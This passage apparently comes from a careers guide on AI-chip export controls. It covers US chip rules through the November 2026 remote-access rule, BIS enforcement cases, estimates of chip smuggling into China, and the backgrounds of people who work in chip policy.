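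Nvidia responded with the H20. A chip with its TPP of 2,368 needs at least 740 mm² of silicon to keep its performance density below 3.2. The density rule worked in that it forces Nvidia to use a die almost as big and expensive as an H100's for a chip with about 15 percent of the H100's calculating speed.

However, the 2023 rule dropped the limit on links and didn't limit memory speed. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, faster than the A100's, and its memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed often matters more than calculating speed when a finished model is answering users, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the January 2026 rule has a separate limit on memory speed.

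The officials had to choose numbers in public, and Nvidia could then take months to design around them, so it would be unfair to call the officials incompetent. But the history suggests that anyone drafting such a rule would benefit from spending a week designing the best chip it would still allow. That takes an engineer who has designed chips or at least worked closely with people who do.

Legal drafting causes different problems. The summary of the January 2026 rule limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, but the amended regulations in the Federal Register omit that condition. They do cap exports to China at half of what has gone to US customers, which would exclude a chip with no US sales. However, a chip launched in March 2026 could qualify after a few months of US sales. The introduction also describes the cap as half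 of the units shipped, while the regulation counts total TPP. These measures are equivalent for a single product with fixed specifications, but could differ if the maker sold versions with different speeds and treated them as one product. A careful lawyer would have spotted the missing condition, but it would probably have taken an engineer to see why the unit might matter.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

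Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, according to the Associated Press article *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The New York Times had reported that one relationship was with a businesswoman whom US intelligence suspects of being a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies. News reports identified her as a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that has bought Nvidia chips. BIS filed the latest rule four days after the resignation, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal.

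The scandal may explain the timing, but the problem was much older. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley that calls the new rule "long-awaited". Under that BIS opinion, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia.

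Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

An engineer probably helped choose that number, and should have. Dividing it by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives about 760 chips. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed for a month, these would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations, roughly two and a half times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. That is very little computing for a leading developer today, so the threshold looks strict. Because BIS set it in TPP, a customer reaches it with fewer chips as chips get faster.

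A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting from several places, so the rule adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Deciding which connections count also takes an engineer, since almost every data centre has some connection to others. Data centres without such links would still each get their own allowance. That probably wouldn't help much with training, which needs fast connections between chips, but a company could easily run copies of a finished model in ten different places.

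There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos or products for users. The same chips can run a recommender and later train a language model, so someone will have to work out how a data centre could prove to BIS which it was doing, preferably without handing over its customers' data.

The trade analysts' part of the rule is the list of five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The analysts' work will continue because the Commerce Secretary can add countries, and smugglers can move to a new one faster than BIS can amend a regulation.

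The rule's legal structure follows from the 2009 opinion. BIS required a licence for the chips themselves, based on what the data centre will do with them, rather than declaring remote access to be an export. A lawyer also had to settle what happens when a data centre buys its chips for permitted customers and takes on a big Chinese customer a year later. Under the rule, this change of use needs a licence, even if the company that now holds the chips had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement. US law normally ignores small amounts of controlled American content in foreign goods, but the November rule removes that allowance when someone knows about the forbidden use.

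Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster think some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements are open to challenge. A company that relied on BIS's published opinion for years has an obvious complaint when BIS then treats its business as a problem.

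This is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirement to seek public comment first. The clear advantage is speed, because a company with advance notice could rush its shipments out before the rule took effect. The disadvantage is that outside engineers see the definitions only once they are law.

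BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy. One rule from a very unusual month doesn't prove a lasting change, but people who join BIS to write rules may not have much say in what the rules contain. A candidate could reasonably ask in an interview who drafted the agency's last few rules.

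### Enforcing the rules

BIS's special agents are criminal investigators. They interview suppliers, search premises, stop shipments at ports and prepare cases for prosecutors. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave BIS more investigative powers, including border searches and undercover operations, according to GAO. BIS can impose civil penalties itself, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, so agents also need evidence that will stand up in court.

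Analysts look for cases by comparing licence records with shipping data, company registers and intelligence reports. A typical lead might be a six-month-old trading company with no website that has just ordered $40 million of servers. Their work can lead to action short of prosecution, such as a warning letter to a careless exporter or a proposal to put a buyer on the Entity List. GAO counted 1,846 preventive actions and cases with charges in 2023, up from 1,403 in 2013. The total mixes warning letters with seizures and criminal charges, so it is a poor guide to how much illegal trade BIS stopped.

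Export control officers work abroad, usually from an embassy or consulate, and do many of the end-use checks. A pre-licence check establishes whether the buyer exists and could plausibly use the goods, and a post-shipment verification establishes whether the goods arrived and are still there. If an officer can't confirm that a buyer is genuine, BIS can put it on the Unverified List, which warns exporters and restricts what they may send. Officers also need the host country's cooperation, and in China the Commerce Ministry has to agree to each visit.

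Knowing the hardware helps an officer verify a count of servers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China, and alleged that the group had put out dummy machines to deceive inspectors. Counting boxes and reading labels would not expose the dummies, but an officer who knows the hardware can ask the operator to switch on some machines and have them report their chips' serial numbers.

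Remote access makes these visits less conclusive. An officer may find every server in place and working, while a Chinese company is using all of them over the internet. To enforce the November rule, officers will need to examine contracts, payment records and logs of computer use. A separate 2025 GAO study had already found that BIS's checks on exported firearms suffered from staffing gaps, limited training and poor data. Training will probably be at least as much of a problem for data centres, which are much more complicated to inspect than gun shops.

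Operation Gatekeeper, a Justice Department case from December 2025, shows the uses and limits of technical evidence. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their recipients. Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation and alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels on chips with those of a made-up company called Sandkyan.

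The relabelling mattered because an exporter can send ordinary computer parts to most buyers in China without a licence, but needs one to send an H100. The government therefore had to be able to show that these parts were H100s and H200s. An engineer can usually tell from the circuit board, the serial number and the software stored on the device, even if the label is false.

The next step is the calculation a licensing officer does. Both chips have a TPP of 15,824, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so both fall under paragraph a and needed a licence for China. With such a wide margin, a defence lawyer would have had little to argue about. A case about a chip close to the line, like the H20, could turn into a long dispute between expert witnesses over die areas and data sheets. The later change in policy on H200s wouldn't have helped the defendants either, because it made a licence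 easier to get but exporters still need one.

To win a criminal conviction under export law, prosecutors must show both that the goods needed a licence and that the defendants knew they were acting unlawfully. The false papers and labels are much better evidence of that knowledge than any measurement, because people rarely relabel goods they believe they are allowed to ship.

The question in the Cadence case was who had bought the company's design tools. Cadence knew exactly what the tools were, so hardly any technical measurement was needed, but the orders came from "Central South CAD Center", an alias of the National University of Defense Technology. Some of the most damaging evidence was an email in which Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. A patient investigator who could read Chinese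 and go through years of emails would have been more useful there than a chip designer.

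## Researching chip policy at think tanks and nonprofits

A think-tank researcher's job is to find out something an official needs to know, mostly from public evidence, and then to get the official to use it. The researcher has no power to approve or forbid anything and, unlike an investigator at BIS, can't obtain a company's emails.

IAPS's *Researchers / Senior Researchers*, a summer 2025 advertisement for posts on its compute policy team, describes the duties well. Researchers divide their time between long projects and quick ones, such as policy memos and answers to officials' questions. They also talk to government agencies, AI companies and other think tanks, and comment on colleagues' drafts. Senior researchers choose the research questions, lead projects, review other people's work and try to become the experts officials turn to first.

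IAPS wanted people to study the scale of chip smuggling, technical ways to stop it, China's progress in making its own chips, the security of data centres, and possible controls on remote access. The last topic raises good research questions because officials have to answer them by a particular date. BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, so someone who started that autumn would have had about a year to work out, for example, how much rented computing should count as "significant". No official has a deadline for deciding how AI will change the balance of power, though that question may be more interesting.

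A researcher chooses a question, gathers evidence, makes an estimate, writes a brief and takes it to policymakers. The best-documented example is the work on how many AI chips smugglers bring into China.

### Estimating how many chips were smuggled

The number of AI chips smuggled each year matters to anyone dividing up BIS's staff or budget. A few hundred would hardly justify a new law, while a few hundred thousand would mean that the controls had serious gaps. Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of CNAS first studied the question in 2023. Their best guess for that year was hundreds of chips, or plausibly the low thousands (CNAS, 2023). They estimated the total for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

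By then they had much more evidence. Journalists had interviewed smugglers and described single orders of thousands of chips. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for banned chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who mentioned their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 98,400 chips, but only some sellers gave a figure and some listings were probably fake. Grunewald and Fist treated the listings mainly as evidence that a market existed.

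The estimate combines two routes. In the first, many small sellers in China get chips through shell companies abroad. In the second, a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys chips openly, supposedly for its own data centre, and sends some to China.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers in China | 38 | 150 |
| Chips each seller moves per month | 17 | 1,000 |
| Cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 | 10 |
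| Chips each front buys per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share each front sends to China | 40% | 99% |

Grunewald and Fist based the number of sellers on a Wall Street Journal investigation that found about 70, and they roughly halved and doubled that figure to get a range. They estimated the number of fronts by counting about ten cloud companies in each of four countries and assuming that no more than a quarter were smuggling. They capped each front's purchases at 100,000 chips because bigger orders tend to get into the news.

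A researcher can do a rough version of the calculation by hand. For a range this wide, a sensible midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high figures. That gives about 75 sellers, each selling 130 chips a month, and 75 × 130 × 12 is 117,000 chips a year. The same method gives about 60,000 for the second route.

Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for every input and records the total. They assigned a 75 percent chance to the first route being the only major one, 20 percent to smugglers using both routes, and 5 percent to their whole approach being wrong. The median result was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

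The weakest input is the number of chips each seller moves. The top of that range is 59 times the bottom, while the top of the range for the number of sellers is only four times the bottom. The low figure of 17 chips a month is also odd, because it comes to about 200 a year, which Grunewald and Fist give as the *average* for a seller in the press reports. If all 75 sellers had moved that many, the total would have been only 15,000.

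They went higher because journalists had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Those add up to 9,200, so 15,000 for a whole year looks too low. But the authors concede that journalists are likelier to hear about big orders, while the most professional smugglers may avoid journalists altogether. It's impossible to tell from the data which effect is larger, so the 140,000 estimate depends heavily on the authors' judgement.

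### From an estimate to a brief

An estimate this uncertain can still be useful if the advice would be the same across most of the range. Grunewald and Fist argued that a bigger budget for BIS would pay for itself if it led to penalties on 2,100 smuggled chips a year. That sounds easy at the middle of the range, where it is 1.5 percent of 140,000 chips. At the bottom, it is 21 percent of 10,000, which would be an unusually high success rate for any police force. A good brief would include both the strong case for more enforcement at the middle of the range and the doubtful one at the bottom.

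The paper makes six recommendations and names who should act on each. The most detailed is for BIS to require a report whenever more than 100 controlled AI chips change owner or location abroad within three months. Grunewald and Fist explain that BIS could do this with its existing powers and budget, and they modelled the requirement on one for thermal imaging cameras. They also drafted the regulation, including the serial numbers that owners would have to report, so an official who likes the idea can start by editing their text.

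Researchers then have to get their work in front of officials. They can do this through meetings, by answering officials' requests, or by formally commenting on a rule. CNAS (2024) commented on the October 2023 chip rule in February 2024, citing the authors' earlier papers on smuggling. Anyone can comment on the new remote-access rule while its comment period lasts, and a good comment would also be a useful writing sample for a job applicant.

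### Nvidia's objections and a newer estimate

In May 2025, a month before the paper came out, Nvidia's Jensen Huang denied that there was any evidence of diversion, as Droulers reported in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*. This is the obvious objection to the paper. Grunewald and Fist argue that exporters have little reason to find out where their chips end up, because they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and that BIS has too few people to find out itself. Detailed evidence would therefore be scarce even if smuggling were common.

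That answer is fair, but it only explains why evidence might be missing. It can't show that the smuggling happened, let alone whether it involved 15,000 chips or 140,000.

Huang has since changed his position. Nvidia had removed and then reinstated him by the time he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. He still denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

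The remaining disagreement is about scale. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", in a statement quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Whether that is right depends on what smuggling is compared with. The newest detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts smuggled computing power at about 3 percent of the world's total but a third of China's. So smuggling could be very important to US policy even if it is unimportant to Nvidia's sales.

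Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and computing, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. It gave a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. A chip that calculates 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, they listed every alleged case they could find of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, they estimated chip sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller, much as Grunewald and Fist had, which gave a median of 700,000.

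| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, chips | 2024 | about 140,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Epoch AI, chips | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI, chips | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | to end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1,593,000 |

(The range in the first row is Epoch AI's calculation.)

The two estimates for 2024 are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for the number of sellers and their sales from the earlier paper. Any mistake in those ranges would affect both estimates. The list of alleged cases is newer evidence, but about nine-tenths of it comes from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, and prosecutors have not yet proved the allegations in court.

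The adjustment for undetected smuggling is even less certain. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and prosecutors had found about 25 percent of it, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at similar rates. If 100,000 smuggled chips are known, the total would be a million at a 10 percent detection rate and 125,000 at 80 percent.

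The big alleged cases, however, look much more like the second route, in which a large company buys in bulk. Grunewald and Fist had given that route only a 20 percent chance of being a major one in 2024. If bulk diversion has taken over since then, counting small sellers online will become less and less reliable. An analyst who updates the estimate in 2027 should probably spend more time on data-centre inventories and less on Chinese shopping sites.

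Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which doesn't count as smuggling. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

### Mapping the supply chain before 2022

Before the October 2022 export controls, officials had to know which parts of chipmaking the United States and its allies could withhold from China. Researchers at CSET worked on this question for several years. In January 2021, Saif Khan, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson published *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, which set out which countries' firms supplied each stage of the industry.

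For each machine, material or piece of software, the researcher lists the companies that make it, where they are headquartered, their market shares and whether a Chinese firm could replace them. This is slow work. A control has a good chance of working if every capable supplier is in a country that might cooperate, as with extreme ultraviolet lithography. If a Chinese firm already makes a decent substitute, the control mostly reduces foreign companies' sales. The researcher needs to understand company accounts and technical catalogues, and to know enough engineering to tell when two products with similar names do different jobs.

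CSET also studied the buyers in *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 report by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu on the Chinese military's access to AI chips. According to Grunewald and Fist, the report showed that military units and state-owned defence companies were getting American-designed chips despite rules aimed at military buyers and uses. The research required reading Chinese procurement records, a rarer skill in Washington than running a simulation.

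The finding suggested that rules based on the buyer's identity weren't working. The October 2022 controls, issued four months later, applied to every buyer in China. CSET's research may have influenced them, given the timing and the fact that its founding director, Jason Matheny, had taken a White House technology post in 2021. But government officials had their own intelligence about the same buyers and may have reached the same conclusion independently.

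### Measuring a data centre from orbit

A more recent question is how much computing power China can supply with its own chips. The argument over selling H200s to China depends partly on the answer, because the sales matter less if Huawei can already fill big data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is an Epoch AI study of one of the largest sites, in Inner Mongolia.

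Cottier and Bye began with commercial satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. They identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each building and worked out how much heat the units could remove. They excluded one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI servers. The remaining four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.

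The images also suggested that three of the four buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which meant that the fans were turning.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Counting each 910C as 0.76 H100-equivalents, they put the site's total at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000.

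Horinger's estimated capacity is about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. With the Colossus 2 figure held fixed, the range is roughly 3 to 12 percent. Horinger is therefore far smaller on any of these assumptions, a much more secure conclusion than the 7 percent estimate.

This doesn't mean that China as a whole has 7 percent of American computing power. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Chinese companies can spread their chips over many smaller buildings. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about eight times Horinger's capacity.

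### Judging whether research had an effect

Think tanks like to claim credit for laws, and funders and employers welcome such claims. Readers can check a claim by arranging the research, the rule or bill, and any other likely causes by date.

Grunewald and Fist recommended location verification, a software feature that lets a chip's owner prove roughly where the chip is. The chip answers a signal from a trusted server, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen can't answer a server in Singapore, some 2,600 kilometres away, in less than about 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so if an answer arrives in five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server.

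The Chip Security Act would require something similar, and in early December 2026 it came close to becoming law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and his was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The bill's progress is not clear evidence of the paper's influence, because members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025 and the paper came out in June. The paper mentions the bill, along with an April 2025 bill to reward whistleblowers, which is another of the paper's recommendations.

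The 2025 paper therefore can't have caused either bill. Earlier work by the same researchers might have helped, and so might conversations that left no public record. The paper could also have helped keep the Chip Security Act alive for the next year and a half by giving the bill's supporters a number to quote. The dates can't prove any of these possibilities.

The Huang scandal is a strong rival explanation for the bill's progress. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that it had made Congress more likely to act (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). The smuggling estimate had been public for 17 months by then, so the scandal very likely affected the timing.

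Grunewald and Fist wanted automatic checks because smugglers can fool human inspectors. The bill as drafted would also accept inspections or a company's own statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It could therefore pass without requiring the automatic checks, which the researchers thought most important.

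A distinctive detail is better evidence of influence than a shared goal. If BIS one day requires reports on transfers of more than 100 chips over three months, with the paper's list of items to report, it will be reasonable to think that somebody there drew on the paper. Testimony from the officials who drafted a rule is also useful, although they may overstate a paper's influence out of politeness to the researchers who ask.

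Failed recommendations also matter when judging a researcher's influence. Grunewald and Fist urged Congress to fund BIS's full budget request for 2026, and Congress gave BIS less than half of the requested increase. Even full funding would have been weak evidence of their influence, because the White House had requested the money before their paper came out. Someone hiring a researcher who claims to have "shaped" a law could ask for one recommendation that was not adopted and an explanation of why.

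### How this research goes wrong

The most common failure is false precision. Advocates have repeated the figure of 140,000 smuggled chips without the range, which makes a guess between 10,000 and several hundred thousand sound like an exact count. The original paper stated the uncertainty clearly but put the median in the executive summary, where everyone would see it. Writing "probably more than 100,000, but possibly as few as 10,000" would be clumsier but harder to misuse.

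Technical readers should check the inputs too. Epoch AI's main text gives the top of the range for detected smuggling as 80 percent, but a footnote gives 60 percent. The discrepancy probably doesn't change the central estimate much, but anyone reproducing the result would need to know which figure is right.

Dependence on anonymous industry sources is harder to fix. The account of the 2,400-chip order came from The Information, a technology news site whose reporter interviewed eight smugglers. A smuggler may exaggerate to attract customers, and nobody outside the newsroom can check. Many estimates then repeat the same few stories, so five reports that agree may have only two or three original sources. SemiAnalysis's private data raises a similar problem.

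Some sources also profit if people believe them. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, senators cited a report by Culper Research, a short seller, that alleged China still accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue. Short sellers make money when a company's share price falls. The allegation may be true, but a researcher should look for customs data, court filings or company accounts that support it before passing it on to an official.

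Research can also reach conclusions that suit its funder. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much work on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the CNAS smuggling paper, though CNAS states that it keeps full editorial control. The best evidence that the money didn't determine the paper's estimate is that the same authors published a very low figure for 2023, when they had little evidence of large-scale smuggling. This doesn't show the same about their recommendations, because their 2023 paper was already about how to prevent smuggling, and they recommended stronger enforcement both times even though their estimate rose enormously. Stronger enforcement may well be right, but it is unclear what finding would have led them to recommend less.

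Industry research has the same problem in reverse. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, Democratic congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could meet them. Foster cosponsors the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, so his account should also be treated with some caution.

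## Which backgrounds are hired and what each must learn

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the 2025 smuggling estimate, both went into policy without having made chips for a living. Grunewald was a programmer. Fist spent four years as a machine-learning engineer and led a strategy team at an AI hardware company, according to *Tim Fist*, a profile from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. Newcomers usually know one of hardware, trade or law, and have to learn enough of the other two to avoid embarrassing mistakes.

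Fifteen careers, including those two, illustrate the routes into the field. They were chosen for variety from biographies published by employers, universities and event hosts, so they can't show how common each route is. Think tanks post staff biographies and BIS mostly doesn't, so the sample includes few of the officials who hold most of the jobs. It also leaves out people who applied but were never hired.

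### How much hardware knowledge is enough

80,000 Hours' guide to AI hardware careers says the expertise most in demand takes some years of studying or working with hardware. But 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* says that many roles need less technical depth than people assume, and that Washington employers often value an ordinary computer science degree highly.

Both are probably right, but about different jobs. Setting the alignment limit for lithography machines takes years of experience, while a person estimating how many chips smugglers moved needs to read a data sheet correctly and know when to call an engineer.

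Hiring at IAPS fits the more relaxed answer. In its 2025 advertisement for compute researchers, IAPS said it preferred technical candidates who had worked on semiconductors, AI chip design or secure computing infrastructure. Yet none of the eight biographies on its *Compute Policy* page mentions a job at a chip company. The team has two former BIS officials, a former head of AI policy at the British Treasury, a lawyer who worked in the Senate and the White House, and several people with computing degrees. Short biographies leave things out, and IAPS may have wanted a chip designer and failed to get one. Still, a lack of factory experience doesn't rule candidates out there.

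The table compares seven backgrounds. The last column is a judgement about the fastest way to convince a sceptical employer.

| Background | What it brings | What it usually lacks | Quickest credible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab process engineer | Knows which machines a factory can't do without | How AI developers use chips; export law | A short note on what one equipment control catches and misses |
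| Chip designer or hardware-security engineer | Can predict how a maker will get round a limit | Who could legally impose a measure, and who would pay | A paper design for the best chip a current rule allows, with a better rule |
| Computer or data-centre engineer | Knows what networks, power use and logs reveal | Chip manufacturing; who the customers really are | A workable test for when two data centres count as one |
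| Trade or supply-chain analyst | Can follow goods through customs data | Which shipments contain AI chips, and how many | One trade flow converted into chips and checked by an engineer |
| Export-control lawyer or compliance officer | Knows what a definition covers and what evidence it takes to prove a breach | Whether the legal terms match real products | Ten chips classified from their data sheets |
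| China specialist who reads Chinese | Finds and interprets Chinese records | Statistics and hardware | A small published data set of chip purchases |
| Investigator or journalist | Gets documents and gets people to talk | Ways to estimate what nobody has found | An estimate written with a quantitative researcher |

### Engineers

A process engineer runs or improves one of the hundreds of steps in making a chip. BIS needs this expertise for equipment licences, and think tanks need it to judge China's progress in making its own chips. The expertise tends to be deep but narrow. An engineer with ten years in etching may know little about lithography and nothing about how a language model uses memory.

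None of the fifteen people had worked in a fab, so an engineer coming from one has no example among them to follow. A sensible first project would be a note on an export control the engineer knows from work. For example, US rules treat a lithography machine more strictly if it can align layers to within 1.5 nanometres. A lithography engineer could explain whether new software or better servicing would let a factory bring a machine that aligns to within 2 nanometres under that limit after delivery. If so, the distinction would be of little use. The engineer would have to work from published material, because employers' process data stays confidential after a move to a policy job.

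Engineers at BIS may cover more technologies than many of them expect. Jason Chauvin joined in January 2021 and became its lead engineer for spacecraft. According to the U.S. government's *Jason Chauvin*, a 2025 fellowship profile, he was also a licensing officer for three of the ten categories on the Commerce Control List: navigation and avionics, marine technology, and aerospace and propulsion. The technical contact for the November 2026 rule on remote access heads a division that covers AI, computers and telecommunications, so a chip designer who joined to work on AI chips could well spend part of the week on network equipment.

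Chip designers are useful mainly because they can reason about a problem the way Nvidia would. Hardware-security engineers know how to make a chip prove facts about itself, such as its location, to someone who doesn't trust its owner. *Techies Wanted*, a career guide for people with technical backgrounds, lists chip design, secure hardware, cryptography and distributed systems as good preparation. It argues that people with these backgrounds can make many of the important contributions without knowing policy, but that they need policy knowledge to design whole regulatory schemes or deal with policymakers.

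Engineering skill is enough to build a prototype, but most posts at BIS and in think tanks also require some knowledge of law and the market. A chip designer who proposes a tracking feature will immediately be asked whether BIS could require it under existing law, whether foreign customers would accept it and who would be liable if it failed. Officials can't use the proposal until the designer can answer these questions.

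Fist and Mark Horowitz are the two people here who came from the hardware industry. Fist worked in strategy, so he is at best a partial example of a designer's route. He went on to lead AI policy work at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, with a second affiliation at CNAS. His early smuggling research with Grunewald gave him a public record. Horowitz co-founded the memory-interface company Rambus in 1990. He is still a Stanford engineering professor and writes for policymakers in that role. His chapter in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review covers the chip supply chain.

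A senior engineer gives up the least under Horowitz's arrangement. 80,000 Hours also suggests keeping a technical job while advising people who already work on policy. In an hour-long call, an adviser can stop a think tank from publishing a chip's speed at twice its true value. Advisers need to disclose their employer, since an Nvidia engineer who comments on limits for Nvidia's chips has an obvious interest in the outcome.

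Onni Aarne's career complicates the idea that hardware mechanisms are only for hardware people. Aarne has degrees in computer science and data science, and began working on compute policy in 2022. According to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, Aarne is best known for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, including location verification. Four years of concentrated work on one problem seem to have made up for the lack of a chip-design job. (Somebody who has designed chips still has to check that the mechanism would work in silicon.)

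Computer and data-centre engineers have become more valuable since the November rule. They know what a billing log records and how a customer could disguise a training run. They are also natural candidates for IAPS's work on data-centre security. They usually need to learn about the earlier stages of the supply chain, from chip design to shipment.

Grunewald is the closest example, with a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and a master's in interaction design. The publications listed beside IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* show how a former programmer learned what those degrees didn't cover. They include the smuggling paper with Fist, a primer on how China makes AI chips, and an argument for a bigger BIS budget with Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation. The primer is the one to imitate, because writing an introduction to an unfamiliar subject forces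 the author to learn it, and experts enjoy correcting a draft.

### Trade analysts, lawyers and officials

Trade analysts could fill a gap described by Matt Borman, who spent more than two decades at BIS and left as a senior licensing official in 2025. In Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*, he explained that BIS had little expertise on what left the country under its licences until George W. Bush's second term. Exporters use only about half of the licences they get, so the number of approvals is a poor guide to shipments. BIS still lacks complete information on goods leaving third countries, and Borman wanted better data and "enough individuals who can pull all that together".

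Trade expertise can lead to a career in semiconductor governance, as it did for John VerWey. He worked for the US Trade Representative, the US International Trade Commission and the Commerce Department, according to CSET's *John VerWey*. He then advised on export controls and supply chains at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's research centres, and held a fellowship at CSET. A laboratory post like this puts a trade specialist among scientists who can answer technical questions.

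Such an analyst must be able to estimate how many chips a shipment contains from its dollar value. Suppose a new company in Malaysia imports $40 million of servers at $400,000 each, or 100 servers. If each holds eight H100s, as Nvidia's own H100 server does, the shipment contains 800 chips. Multiplying by the H100's total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824 gives about 12.7 million, just over the November rule's threshold of 12 million. The arithmetic takes two minutes, but the analyst has to know that a server like this holds eight chips. Had the company bought ordinary office servers, the same $40 million would have paid for far more machines, and possibly none would have needed a licence.

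Janet Egan also came to the subject from supply chains, but from the policy side. She was the first director of policy in Australia's Office of Supply Chain Resilience and worked on 5G security, foreign investment and critical infrastructure, according to Just Security's *Janet Egan*. She has degrees in arts and public policy, the latter a master's from Harvard. At CNAS she became deputy director of the technology programme, with a focus on computing resources. She had already advised a government on which foreign equipment to trust in its telephone networks, and compute policy raises similar questions.

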